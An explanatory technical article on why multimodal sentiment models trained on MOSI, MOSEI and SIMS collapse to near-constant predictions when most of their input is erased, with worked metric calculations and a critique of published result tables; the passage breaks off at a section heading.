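# Why different multimodal models give the same output when their inputs are heavily corrupted

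## Multimodal sentiment models, missing data and the scores used

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that combines more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, audio and video, into a single output. In real use, some of the input goes missing, as when a microphone cuts out or speech recognition garbles half a sentence. Researchers imitate this by erasing part of the input and measuring how much worse the model does. When they erase most of it, models with quite different architectures often converge on nearly the same output, which they give for almost every example. Their accuracy can still look respectable. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Data*, Zhang, Wang and Yu (2024) tested eight models with 90% of every modality erased. On the largest of their three datasets, five of the eight scored between 71.1% and 71.5% at telling negative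 clips from the rest. A model that ignored its input and always gave the more common answer would have scored 71.0%.

### The task and its datasets

Multimodal sentiment analysis is the task of judging from a short video clip how positive or negative the speaker is. *Learning Modality-Specific Representations with Self-Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clip in which a film reviewer says, "Just not enough depth to be interesting." A model receives this clip as three sequences: the seven words, measurements of the voice, and measurements of the face. It returns one number, such as −1.5 for a moderately negative opinion. The words in this clip are almost enough to judge the opinion. If the reviewer had said "well, that was something", the model would also need a cue from the voice or face, such as a sigh or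 a grin.

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. MOSI consists of 2,199 clips from 93 YouTube videos of people reviewing films. MOSEI extends it to 22,856 clips, with about 1,000 speakers and 250 topics. Both use a sentiment scale from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive). SIMS consists of 2,281 clips in Chinese from films, television dramas and variety shows, and its scale runs from −1 to +1. *Divide and Conquer* (September 2026) still tests on all three.

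| Dataset | Training clips | Validation clips | Test clips | Negative in test | Neutral in test | Positive in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOSI | 1,284 | 229 | 686 | 379 | 30 | 277 |
| MOSEI | 16,326 | 1,871 | 4,659 | 1,350 | 1,025 | 2,284 |
| SIMS | 1,368 | 456 | 457 | 248 | 69 | 140 |

Papers on these datasets usually report only the sizes of the splits, so the last three columns are inferred from scores that Zhang and colleagues published. When they removed the text entirely, one of the eight models, TETFN, scored 57.77% on MOSI with neutral clips left out and 55.25% with them kept in. Another, TFR-Net, got the same two scores when they removed a second modality along with the text. If those models answered "negative" every time, the only counts that fit both scores are 379 negative clips out of 656 that are not neutral and 686 in all. These counts agree with *AFR-BERT*,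 which merges neutral clips with negative ones and reports 277 positive test clips and 409 others. The same arithmetic gives the MOSEI and SIMS rows, though for SIMS it works only if the two-class score counts neutral clips as negative.

The balance of MOSI shifts between training and test. In the counts of *AFR-BERT*, 679 of the 1,284 training clips are positive (53%), against 277 of the 686 test clips (40%). A model that always chose the commoner side of the training set would therefore be on the wrong side for most of the test set. The shift also shows up within the negative side. Zhang and colleagues put weakly negative clips at 15.5% of the training set and 22.7% of the test set, where they form the largest of seven classes. Seven equal classes would hold 14.3% each, so in training this class barely stands out. (Which class they mean is not quite certain, because their figure captions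 list "weakly negative" before "negative", the reverse of the usual order.)

The share of neutral clips also depends on how "neutral" is defined. In the MOSEI test set, 22% of clips have a score of exactly zero. Rounding scores to the nearest whole number adds clips with slightly positive or negative scores, which raises the neutral share to about 41%. *MIAR* (2026) therefore doesn't contradict the table above when it reports a neutral share of 41.8%, apparently for MOSEI as a whole.

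### How researchers corrupt the input

The missing rate, r, is the share of each modality's sequence that the experimenter erases before giving it to the model. Zhang and colleagues picked the positions at random, separately for each modality, and replaced the content there with a placeholder. For text the placeholder is [UNK], the token that BERT, a pre-trained language model, uses for a word outside its vocabulary. For audio and video it is zero. If x is the original content at a position, p is the placeholder, and k is a random variable that equals 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise, the model receives kx + (1 − k)p.

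Erasure happens after software has turned the sound and the picture into lists of numbers. Librosa extracts features of the audio, and OpenFace extracts features of the face. An erased stretch of video is therefore a run of zeros where the facial measurements should be, not a black screen.

At r = 0.5, the reviewer's sentence about depth might reach the model with "not", "depth" and "interesting" in their original positions and [UNK] replacing the other four words. At r = 0.9, one word survives, or none. The average MOSI clip is only a little longer, at 12 words and 4.2 seconds according to *Multi-Modal Fusion Emotion Recognition Method of Speech Expression Based on Deep Learning*, so at r = 0.9 a typical clip keeps about one random word, which could be "boring" or "the".

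Zhang and colleagues ran every model at ten missing rates, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds. They left out r = 1.0 because nothing would remain to analyse. Their main score for each model is the mean over the ten rates, so good results on clean clips can mask a collapse at the highest rates. They chose the best saved version of each model separately for each type of metric, so an accuracy and an error in the same row may come from different weights.

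A missing modality is a different case, in which one whole modality is absent and the others stay intact. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Senti-iFusion*, call this inter-modality missingness and call gaps within a sequence intra-modality missingness. They simulate both at once with the same placeholders. The difference matters when interpreting results, because a model that has lost all its text may still have an intact voice recording, whereas at r = 0.9 it has only a small part of each modality.

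It also matters whether a model sees corrupted data during training. Many sentiment models train on complete clips and encounter gaps only at test time, a problem Lin and Hu (2023) set out to address in *MissModal*. Other models also train on corrupted clips, so they may learn what a placeholder means. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps by retraining their model, LNLN, without corrupted data. Its average seven-class accuracy on MOSI fell from 34.3% to 30.1%, but one version of its two-class F1 score barely changed (72.7 to 72.5), so a reader who looked only at that F1 score would miss the benefit of training on corrupted data.

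### Eight models

The eight models in the 2024 comparison differ mainly in how they combine the modalities:

- MISA splits each modality's representation into a part that all modalities share and a part specific to that modality.
- Self-MM, the model of Yu and colleagues, generates a separate sentiment label for each modality and trains on these alongside the human label.
- MMIM trains the fused representation to keep as much information as possible about the separate modalities.
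- CENET feeds audio and video cues into the layers of a pre-trained language model.
- TETFN lets the text steer the exchange between modalities, and borrows Self-MM's method of generating labels.
- TFR-Net, introduced in *Transformer-based Feature Reconstruction Network for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, learns to rebuild the erased features.
- ALMT uses the text as a query to pick out relevant parts of the audio and video, and filters out the rest.
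- LNLN builds on ALMT. It estimates how complete the text is and makes up the shortfall with a substitute that it generates from audio and video.

LNLN repairs the text features by averaging them with the substitute, giving the text features a weight of w, the estimated completeness of the text, and the substitute a weight of 1 − w. In training, the correct w for a missing rate of 0.3 is 0.7. TFR-Net and LNLN are designed to handle missing data, while Zhang and colleagues describe most of the other models as designed for complete data.

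### The scores

Since each model outputs a single number per clip, every score below compares that number, the prediction, with the human label.

Acc-7 is seven-class accuracy, the share of samples whose predicted and labelled scores match after both are rounded to the nearest whole number from −3 to +3. Acc-5 is the same except that ±3 is counted as ±2. SIMS has a narrower scale and its own five classes, which *Trustworthy Multimodal Fusion for Sentiment Analysis in Ordinal Sentiment Space* (2024) lists as negative (−1.0 and −0.8), weakly negative (−0.6 to −0.2), neutral (0), weakly positive (0.2 to 0.6) and positive (0.8 and 1.0).

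Acc-2, two-class accuracy, comes in two versions for MOSI and MOSEI. The negative/non-negative version counts neutral clips, those labelled exactly zero, as non-negative. The negative/positive version excludes them. Papers often print both scores with a slash between them, but the order varies. Yu and colleagues put negative/non-negative on the left, while Zhang and colleagues put it on the right.

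Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted by its true share of the clips. The F1 score of a class is 2PR / (P + R). Precision, P, is the share of clips assigned to the class that belong there, and recall, R, is the share of clips in the class that the model assigned to it.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between prediction and label, so lower is better. Correlation (here Pearson's) measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the labels, on a scale from −1 to +1. Adding 2 to every prediction would leave it unchanged, because it ignores their overall level.

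Suppose a model sees five clips on the MOSI scale.

| Clip | Label | Prediction | Same class of seven? | Same side, negative/non-negative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −2.0 | −1.4 | no | yes |
| B | −1.0 | +0.2 | no | no |
| C | 0.0 | +0.3 | yes | yes |
| D | +1.0 | +0.6 | yes | yes |
| E | +3.0 | +2.2 | no | yes |

Acc-7 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Acc-5 is 60%, because clip E now counts as correct. Acc-2 is 80% in the negative/non-negative version and 75% in the negative/positive one, which drops clip C and leaves three correct out of four.

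In the version that keeps clip C, the model correctly labeled one clip negative but missed the other negative clip, so the negative class has P = 1, R = 0.5 and F1 = 0.67. It labeled four clips non-negative, three of them correctly, and missed none, so the non-negative class has P = 0.75, R = 1 and F1 = 0.86. The weighted F1 is 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.86, or 0.78. The mean absolute error is 0.66 and the correlation is 0.96.

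Someone who wrote +0.2 five times without watching anything would still score 60% on the negative/non-negative version of Acc-2. Acc-7 would drop to 20%, and the correlation would be undefined because the predictions do not vary.

### "Lazy" and "shortcut"

A model makes a constant prediction when it gives the same output, or nearly the same, for every input. This can be observed directly, whereas "lazy behaviour" is an interpretation of it. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase for models that, under heavy noise, lean "towards categories with a higher proportion in the training set". On this interpretation, the model has stopped using whatever input survives and relies on the label prior, which is the distribution of labels in the dataset. "Lazy" also implies that the model is at fault, but whether it is depends on how much useful information any model could have extracted from the surviving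 input.

"Lazy training" and "modality laziness" have little to do with this problem. In the theory of very wide neural networks, lazy training is a regime in which the weights move so little from their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. It can occur on clean data, with outputs that vary as they should. Modality laziness is more closely related. When several modalities train together and one of them, usually text, already brings the error down, the parts of the network that handle the others may learn less than they would have alone. This is a defect of training on complete inputs, but it could leave a model with little useful information when the text is missing.

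Shortcut learning is the broader idea that a model may learn a rule that works on its training data and on similar test data but relies on something incidental to the task. A common example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Its output still depends on the input and changes when the cow is on a beach, whereas a constant prediction is the same for every input. Both can occur in the same model, for instance one that learned to rely on a few emotive words and gives a default answer when [UNK] has replaced them all.

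## What the comparisons found at high missing rates

Zhang and colleagues compared eight models on MOSI, sorting test clips into seven classes. On complete clips, the models classified 41% to 46% correctly. With 90% of every modality erased, the seven baselines, which are all the models except LNLN, classified only 18% to 22% correctly. Zhang and colleagues ran six of the baselines from MMSA, an open-source framework for sentiment models, with its default settings, and took the seventh, ALMT, from public code on GitHub.

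The table below gives three-seed averages on MOSI. Acc-2 is the negative/non-negative version. LNLN's figures at r = 0.9 are approximate because they are derived from its overall averages and its scores at the other nine rates.

| Model | Acc-7, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | Acc-2, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | Correlation, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
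| MISA | 43.05 | 28.14 | 17.78 | 81.24 | 69.34 | 58.21 | 0.777 | 0.519 | 0.226 |
| Self-MM | 42.81 | 26.97 | 18.32 | 83.24 | 67.54 | 55.25 | 0.790 | 0.503 | 0.197 |
| MMIM | 45.92 | 28.23 | 18.95 | 81.97 | 66.52 | 51.65 | 0.778 | 0.501 | 0.186 |
| CENET | 43.20 | 28.33 | 19.15 | 81.49 | 66.08 | 54.76 | 0.785 | 0.496 | 0.181 |
| TETFN | 44.07 | 27.55 | 20.75 | 81.10 | 65.06 | 55.88 | 0.794 | 0.492 | 0.186 |
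| TFR-Net | 40.82 | 25.85 | 21.67 | 81.68 | 63.02 | 55.44 | 0.760 | 0.443 | 0.155 |
| ALMT | 42.37 | 28.42 | 20.31 | 82.75 | 65.94 | 56.66 | 0.768 | 0.485 | 0.205 |
| LNLN | 44.56 | 33.92 | about 23.0 | 81.24 | 71.86 | about 56.5 | 0.778 | 0.536 | about 0.2 |

A model that answered "negative" every time would score 55.2% on this version of Acc-2. At r = 0.9, five of the seven baselines score within 1.5 points of that. Weakly negative clips make up 22.7% of the test set, so a model that always chose that class would also beat every baseline's seven-class score at that missing rate.

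The ranking of the baselines also changes. TFR-Net has the lowest Acc-7 on complete clips and the highest at r = 0.9. But at that rate it also has the weakest correlation with the human labels and the largest mean absolute error, 1.53 against 1.35 to 1.38 for the others. Its higher accuracy probably comes more from which classes it predicts by default than from better use of the remaining input.

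### What the models answered

Zhang and colleagues also drew confusion matrices, because scores alone can't show which classes a model chose. A confusion matrix is a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. A perfect model's predictions all fall on the diagonal, and if a model gives every input the same answer, its predictions all fall in a single column.

Zhang and colleagues found that as the missing rate r rises, every model they examined favours certain classes on all three datasets. The most extreme case is Self-MM, which labels every MOSI test clip weakly negative at r = 0.9. TETFN and TFR-Net divide their predictions between negative and weakly negative, apparently at random, so the researchers consider them less lazy than Self-MM, MMIM and MISA. They consider LNLN less lazy still, because no class makes up an extreme share of its predictions.

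The matrix for Self-MM can't describe all three runs behind its average Acc-7 of 18.3%, because choosing weakly negative for every clip in every run would have given an average of 22.7%. The matrix may also show a different saved version of the model from the one behind the Acc-7 score, since the scores in each table row come from different versions. For example, MISA's five-class accuracy on MOSEI at r = 0.9 (28.0%) is lower than its seven-class accuracy (32.3%). That is impossible for a single set of predictions, since any clip in the right one of seven classes is also in the right one of five.

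A model can also fill a single column while giving different numbers for different clips, because any output between about −1.5 and −0.5 rounds to −1. It could even rank the clips correctly within that range. Self-MM's correlation of 0.197 suggests that at least some of its runs kept a little of this variation.

Rounding may also explain part of the contrast between Self-MM and the two supposedly less lazy models. Suppose two models' outputs vary equally little, but one model's outputs all lie close to −1.0 and the other's close to −1.5. The first model fills one column of the matrix. The second fills two, because small fluctuations put its outputs on both sides of a class boundary, and its answers look random within those two classes. TFR-Net's large error would fit outputs further from the middle of the scale, although the matrices can't confirm or rule this out.

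### The explanation from class frequencies

Zhang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to unbalanced classes, because a model can keep its accuracy up by favouring the common classes when erasure hides the content of a clip. They conclude that such models "do not actually learn effective knowledge, even if their performance appears good".

On MOSI, the models barely appear to perform well. At r = 0.9, Self-MM's Acc-7 is the second lowest of the eight models, although Zhang and colleagues describe its accuracy on MOSI as high at high missing rates. Their description fits MOSEI better, where a model can reach 71.0% on Acc-2 by always giving the same answer.

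Class frequencies also explain the MOSEI results better than the MOSI results. At r = 0.9, CENET and TFR-Net reach seven-class accuracies of 42.1% and 41.7% on MOSEI, close to the 41% a model would get by always answering neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LNLN trails on this metric because it predicts neutral less often. They make a similar point about TETFN on SIMS, where favouring the common weakly negative class inflates some of its scores.

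On MOSI, however, Self-MM, TETFN and TFR-Net drifted to the negative side, even though most training clips are positive. Self-MM settled on a class that is not especially common in the training set and is the largest only in the test set. Something other than class frequency must have helped cause this drift.

Zhang and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that most of the models were built for complete data, but this can't explain why TFR-Net, which wasn't, still falls back on two classes. The second comes from a case study of individual clips, including a heavily erased one that both LNLN and ALMT misjudged, which they attribute to the loss of valid information. This differs from laziness, because a model can't ignore evidence that is no longer there.

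### Similar scores and identical predictions

Zhang and colleagues say that many models converge on metrics such as Acc-7 and Acc-5 when r is high. How much they converge depends on the dataset and the metric. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst baselines. The MOSEI rows leave out TETFN because its printed scores on that dataset are unreliable.

| Metric | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
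| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOSI, seven classes | 5.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| MOSI, two classes | 2.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| MOSEI, seven classes | 3.6 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| MOSEI, two classes | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SIMS, five classes | 18.5 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| SIMS, two classes | 11.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

On MOSI the seven-class gap narrows only from about 5 points to about 4. It reaches its minimum of 1.4 points at r = 0.6 and then widens again. The gap is small there because TFR-Net, which started with the lowest accuracy, is losing accuracy more slowly than the other models and is about to overtake them. Chance differences between runs can also be this large. For the four baselines whose variation Zhang and colleagues report, the standard deviation across seeds averages between 1.0 and 2.6 points. The small gap at r = 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the models are behaving alike.

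On MOSEI the seven-class gap nearly triples. This could happen even if every model leans on a default answer, as long as the defaults differ. A model that always answers "neutral" scores about 41%, while one that always answers "strongly positive" scores far less. With only two classes, these models can still score the same, because "neutral" and "strongly positive" both count as non-negative and earn 71.0%.

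The gap between models narrows most on SIMS, partly because some of them did poorly from the start. CENET was already close to uninformative on complete SIMS clips, so heavy corruption can't be what made it uninformative. Its two-class accuracy on those clips is 68.7%, slightly below the 69.4% a model would get by always predicting "negative", and its correlation with the labels is only 0.14. Erasing 90% of the input lowers its accuracy by only three points. CENET, TFR-Net and ALMT have the lowest five-class scores on complete clips. Among the other four models, the gap narrows from 4.5 points to 1.8.

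Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models make identical predictions, because they can have the same accuracy and still disagree about most clips. If each gets 20 clips in 100 right, they may have no correct clips in common. The scores match most closely when the text is removed entirely. Four of the eight models then score exactly 71.02% on the two-class version of MOSEI.

Zhang and colleagues do not make this distinction in one case. When they removed the audio from LNLN's input on MOSI, its average Acc-7 was 33.51%. When they removed the video instead, it was 33.53%. They attributed the similarity to lazy behaviour, with LNLN always predicting the same class. But in both tests the correlation with the labels was about 0.54, slightly higher than with all three modalities present, and a fixed prediction could not produce that correlation. A simpler explanation is that LNLN relies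 mostly on the text, which was available in both tests.

### Errors in the printed tables

Some exact matches in the 2024 tables are copying errors. TETFN's MOSEI scores repeat its MOSI scores at every missing rate, except for Acc-5. Taken at face value, they would mean that TETFN performs identically on two datasets of very different size and balance. TFR-Net's MOSEI scores look genuine except for Acc-5, which repeats the MOSI figures.

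A third set of copied cells is more misleading because it makes Self-MM look robust. In the SIMS results for missing modalities, the model's two-class accuracy and F1 repeat figures from the random erasure experiment. Self-MM therefore appears to score 78.3% without any text, the same as on complete clips. Its five-class accuracy in the same row is 19.8%, about half its score on complete clips.

One of CENET's figures is also wrong. The table lists its five-class accuracy on MOSI as 59.86% at r = 0.7, but as 26.53% at r = 0.6 and 21.67% at r = 0.8. This entry raises CENET's printed average to 37.25%. *TF-Mamba* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives 23.57% instead, which lowers the average to 33.62%.

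Their reprint also misplaces some figures for the older baselines on MOSI. The rows for r = 0.1 and r = 0.2 contain the original figures for r = 0.2 and r = 0.3, which makes those models look worse at light corruption than they were. For instance, MISA's Acc-7 at r = 0.1 is given as 36.25% instead of 40.28%. The rows for r = 0, 0.5 and 0.9 match the original.

### The same behaviour in later models

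TF-Mamba (May 2025) replaces the Transformer layers common in earlier models with Mamba, which processes a sequence step by step and needs computation only in proportion to the sequence's length. It trains on clips with parts randomly erased and learns to reconstruct the missing text. If lazy behaviour came only from Transformers, or only from training on complete clips, TF-Mamba should not show it.

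Li and colleagues report that at r = 0.9 on MOSI, TF-Mamba favours certain classes and shows the lazy behaviour described in 2024. They add that it doesn't fall to random guessing, because it still leans towards classes that carry sentiment. That is a modest defence, since a model that always answered "weakly negative" would do the same. TF-Mamba's Acc-7 at this rate is 22.9%, almost exactly what that constant answer would score, though its correlation of 0.215 suggests that its outputs still carry some information. They also say that TF-Mamba still classifies most clips correctly at r = 0.5, which is generous given its Acc-7 of 33.7%.

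In November 2025 a separate group, also led by a Li, published Senti-iFusion. They report that Self-MM classifies most MOSI clips as weakly negative at a missing rate of 0.9. They call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's outputs shrink to a few values. They find that MISA and DMD, a model that passes information between modalities through a graph, do somewhat better. Both mostly output "negative" or "weakly negative" but keep some sensitivity to the input. They report a stronger class bias in LNLN and in CubeMLP, a lightweight model made of fully connected layers. They say their own model still gives varied answers.

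This finding about LNLN conflicts with the 2024 paper, which presented it as less lazy than the other models, but the two experiments differ. In Senti-iFusion, the missing rate is the share of clips that lose one or two whole modalities, and the experimenters also mask parts of the remaining sequences. LNLN depends heavily on text, so losing all the text in many clips may hurt it more than losing 90% of every modality in every clip. The Senti-iFusion results also come from a single seed, and the paper supports its description of which classes the models favour with score curves but no confusion matrix.

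The TF-Mamba experiments give a partial check because they include a new run of LNLN under the original kind of erasure. On MOSI at r = 0.9, Li and colleagues measured an Acc-7 of 22.0% for LNLN, higher than any of the older baselines. But LNLN's correlation was 0.164, lower than the 0.197 that Zhang and colleagues reported for Self-MM, and its mean absolute error was slightly worse (1.371 against 1.353). LNLN may well spread its answers over more classes than Self-MM, but these figures give little reason to think that the extra variety reflects the clips' sentiment.

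### Clinical data

Evidence from outside sentiment analysis is less direct. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six multimodal models on nine datasets of medical and body-sensor recordings, including heart signals, sleep recordings and intensive-care records. The tests removed either whole channels or continuous stretches of time, at rates of 20% and 50%. The training data had the same kind of gaps as the test data.

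Two features of this benchmark reduce the benefit of giving every case the same prediction. Training gives extra weight to rare classes, so a model gains less by favouring the common ones. The main metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which for a two-class task is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A model that gives every case the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5, however unbalanced the classes are.

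Most of the losses that Zheng and colleagues describe are far from a collapse. On Chapman-Shaoxing, a set of 12-channel heart recordings, removing half the channels lowers the CLIMB model's AUROC by 0.014. On PTB-XL, another such set, it lowers FuseMoE's AUROC by 0.075. The drop is larger in sleep staging, where the model has to identify five stages of sleep. Removing half of each channel lowers Maestro's F1 score, averaged equally over the stages, from 0.698 to 0.443. Maestro may have stopped predicting some stages, but errors spread over all five could produce the same fall.

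A collapse is most likely on Challenge-2012, a set of about 4,000 intensive-care stays, where Zheng and colleagues report unstable runs when whole channels are missing. Results vary widely from seed to seed, which would happen if only some runs collapsed to a constant, but could also have other causes, such as the small size of the dataset. Even a collapsed run would not prove that the removed channels were responsible, because hospital staff take many of these measurements at irregular intervals, so the records are sparse before anyone removes a channel. As with CENET on SIMS, testing whether the removal caused the collapse requires a comparison with the same model and seed on the original records.

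## How to tell that a model is giving one answer to everything

If a model gives every example the same answer, its scores depend only on how common that answer is in the test set. Anyone who knows how common each class is can calculate those scores and look for them in published tables, without running the model. The individual predictions allow more detailed tests, but papers rarely publish them.

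### What a constant answer scores

Suppose a model names the same class for every clip, and this class makes up a share p of the test set. Its accuracy is p. For the class it names, recall is 1, because the model misses no clip of that class, and precision is p, because a share p of its answers are right. The F1 score of that class is therefore 2p / (1 + p). The other classes have an F1 of 0, because the model never names them, so only the named class, with its weight of p, adds to the weighted average:

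weighted F1 = p × 2p / (1 + p) = 2p² / (1 + p)

A model that always answers "negative" is right on 379 of the 656 test clips in MOSI without the neutral clips, so p is 0.5777. Its accuracy is 57.77% and its weighted F1 is 2 × 0.3338 / 1.5777, or 42.31%. The next table gives the same calculation for other answers and datasets. MELD has about 13,000 utterances from the television series *Friends*, each labeled with one of seven emotions.

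| Dataset and classes | Constant answer | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOSI, negative/positive | negative | 57.77 | 42.31 |
| MOSI, negative/positive | positive | 42.23 | 25.07 |
| MOSI, negative/non-negative | negative | 55.25 | 39.32 |
| MOSI, negative/non-negative | non-negative | 44.75 | 27.67 |
| MOSEI, negative/positive | positive | 62.85 | 48.51 |
| MOSEI, negative/positive | negative | 37.15 | 20.12 |
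| MOSEI, negative/non-negative | non-negative | 71.02 | 58.99 |
| SIMS, two classes | negative | 69.37 | 56.82 |
| MELD, seven classes | neutral | 48.1 | 31.3 |

A model's accuracy can match one of these rows by accident, since a model that departs from its default answer on a few clips may gain as many correct answers as it loses. F1 changes in such cases. For example, if a model answers "non-negative" for every MOSEI clip except two, and gets one of those two right, its accuracy is still 71.02%, but its weighted F1 rises from 58.99% to 59.03%.

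The results at r = 0.9 show why F1 is needed as well as accuracy. Self-MM's accuracy on MOSI is 55.25%, exactly what a model would get by always answering "negative". But Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 47.46%, far above the 39.32% that such a model would get, so Self-MM can't have answered "negative" to every clip in all three runs. MISA came much closer to a constant answer on MOSEI, with an accuracy of 71.07% and an F1 of 59.12%. Those scores fit a model that, in an average run, calls about four of the 4,659 clips negative and the rest non-negative.

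### Matches in published tables

Exact matches appear in three sets of experiments once the text is completely removed. In one, Zhang and colleagues removed the text and left the audio and video intact. Another is the most severe Senti-iFusion test, in which Li and colleagues removed one or two whole modalities from every MOSI clip.

The third set is the largest. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on MOSI, MOSEI, MELD and IEMOCAP, which consists of 12 hours of acted dialogue with six emotion labels. First, it required that training assume nothing about what will be missing, because many earlier methods were trained and tested at the same missing rate, so their training matched the test conditions. Second, each method had to use one set of trained weights for complete clips and every missing case. Two methods, CPM-Net and GCNet, were exempt from the first rule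 because they need missing data in training.

The benchmark removes only whole modalities, and at least one always remains. In its fixed protocol, every clip loses the same modalities. In its random protocol, the loss varies from clip to clip, and the experimenters set either the share of modalities missing across the dataset (up to about two thirds) or the probability that a clip loses each modality. Lin and colleagues used ImageBind for the audio and video features, a model that represents several kinds of input in a common form. For the text, they used BERT-type encoders and, for some methods, the larger DeBERTaV3. They averaged results over ten seeds.

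The matches below come from tests without text. Those from Lin and colleagues are for the smaller text encoders.

| Experiment | Dataset | Input left | Models | Accuracy | F1 | Constant answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | MOSI | audio and video | Self-MM, TETFN | 57.77 | 42.31 | negative |
| Zhang and colleagues | MOSEI | audio and video | MISA | 62.85 | 48.51 | positive |
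| Zhang and colleagues | SIMS | audio and video | TETFN | 69.37 | 56.82 | negative |
| Li and colleagues | MOSI | audio and video, or audio | DMD | 42.23 | 25.07 | positive |
| Li and colleagues | MOSI | video | Self-MM | 42.23 | 25.07 | positive |
| Li and colleagues | MOSI | audio, or video | LNLN | 57.77 | 42.31 | negative |
| Lin and colleagues | MOSI | audio and video | BBFN, MTMD, ALMT, NIAT | not given | 42.3 | negative |
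| Lin and colleagues | MOSI | audio and video | MissModal | not given | 25.1 | positive |
| Lin and colleagues | MOSEI | audio and video | ALMT, GMD | not given | 48.5 | positive |
| Lin and colleagues | MELD | audio and video | MTMD | 48.1 | 31.3 | neutral |

These matches are much stronger evidence of identical predictions than similar accuracies are. If Self-MM and TETFN both labeled every MOSI clip negative, their predictions were identical. The benchmark's MOSI and MOSEI matches are slightly weaker evidence because they rest on one score reported to one decimal place.

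On MOSEI without text, TFR-Net and MISA both have a negative/positive accuracy of 62.85%, but TFR-Net's F1 is 48.88%, while MISA's is 48.51%, the score for calling every clip positive. At least one TFR-Net run must therefore have called some clips negative.

Averaging scores across runs can also hide constant output within each run. When Zhang and colleagues removed a second modality along with the text, Self-MM's negative/non-negative scores on MOSI were 51.75% and 35.44% in one of the two cases. No single constant answer gives those scores, but averaging two runs that always answered "negative" with one that always answered "non-negative" would give both, since (55.25 + 55.25 + 44.75) / 3 is 51.75 and (39.32 + 39.32 + 27.67) / 3 is 35.44. It seems that the model gave one answer throughout each run, and that the seed determined which.

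The emotion datasets show that a model's default answer isn't always the most common class, and that different models can have different defaults. On IEMOCAP without text, NIAT, which trains on pairs of clean and noisy clips, scores 23.5% and 8.9%. A model that always predicted a class making up 23.5% of the test set would get the same scores. With DeBERTaV3 as the text encoder, NIAT's scores become 10.5% and 2.0%, which fit always predicting a much rarer class. The scores of TFR-Net and of MCTN, which learns to translate one modality into another, match those from always predicting a third class, which makes up 23.7% of the test set.

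A model can give one answer to everything even when its text input is intact. When only the audio and video are missing and the text is encoded with DeBERTaV3, DCCA and DCCAE, two methods that look for correlated features across modalities, get exactly the same scores on MELD as a model that always answers "neutral".

### Why the same model can end up on either side of zero

Self-MM predicted "negative" for every sample on MOSI in the 2024 experiment and "positive" for every sample in the Senti-iFusion test with video alone. The underlying outputs may have been almost the same in both cases, even though the labels were opposite.

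Two-class scores use only the sign of the output. A model that always outputs −0.05 gets 57.77% of the non-neutral MOSI clips right, and one that always outputs +0.05 gets 42.23%. Their mean absolute errors are almost the same. Changing the output from −0.05 to +0.05 moves it 0.1 further from the 379 negative labels and 0.1 closer to the 277 positive ones, while its distance from the 30 neutral labels stays the same. Over all 686 clips, the error grows by 0.1 × (379 − 277) / 686, or 0.015 on a scale six points wide, while accuracy falls by 15.5 percentage points.

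If one model always outputs a value just above zero and another always outputs one just below, they have the same seven-class accuracy because both values round to zero. MTMD and MissModal seem to fit this pattern in the benchmark. On MOSI without text, their F1 scores are 42.3% and 25.1%, so one appears to classify everything as negative and the other everything as positive. Yet both have a seven-class accuracy of 15.5%, and their errors are close (1.415 and 1.466), so their outputs are probably near zero with opposite signs. If so, MTMD's higher F1 isn't evidence of how well it reads voices or faces.

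### When only the sign is constant

If a model's F1 matches that of a constant answer, this shows that its outputs all had the same sign. The outputs may still have varied in size, and two models with the same F1 may have given very different outputs. BBFN and NIAT both have an F1 of 42.3% on MOSI without text, but BBFN's mean absolute error is 1.385 and NIAT's is 2.056, so NIAT's outputs must be much further from zero.

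The labels in the 2024 paper don't make clear which MOSI class holds 22.7% of the test clips, but it is probably the one centred on −2. NIAT's seven-class accuracy is also 22.7%, and its error is so large (2.056) that its default answer is probably around −2. TETFN has an error of only 1.403 without text and an accuracy of 21.2%, which would fit a default around −1. A model that always answered −1 would therefore probably score about 21%.

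On MOSEI, a model's outputs can all have the same sign and still contain a good deal of information about the labels. Without text, GMD, a method that adjusts how conflicting training signals combine, has an F1 of 48.5%, the score for calling every clip positive. Its error is 1.439, nearly twice that of most other methods. But its outputs have a correlation of 0.427 with the labels, not far below the best in that test (0.459). GMD apparently still ranks the clips fairly well but places them all too high. With DeBERTaV3, its outputs shift in the negative direction instead. Its F1 is then 20.1%, the score for calling every clip negative, but its correlation is still 0.380.

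Subtracting a suitable number from every output might fix much of this, but no adjustment could fix a truly constant model. MCTN with DeBERTaV3 is closer to constant. Its F1 on MOSEI is also 48.5%, but its correlation is only 0.046, and its seven-class accuracy is 41.4%, the same as a model that always answers "neutral" would get.

### An F1 score that rewards a constant

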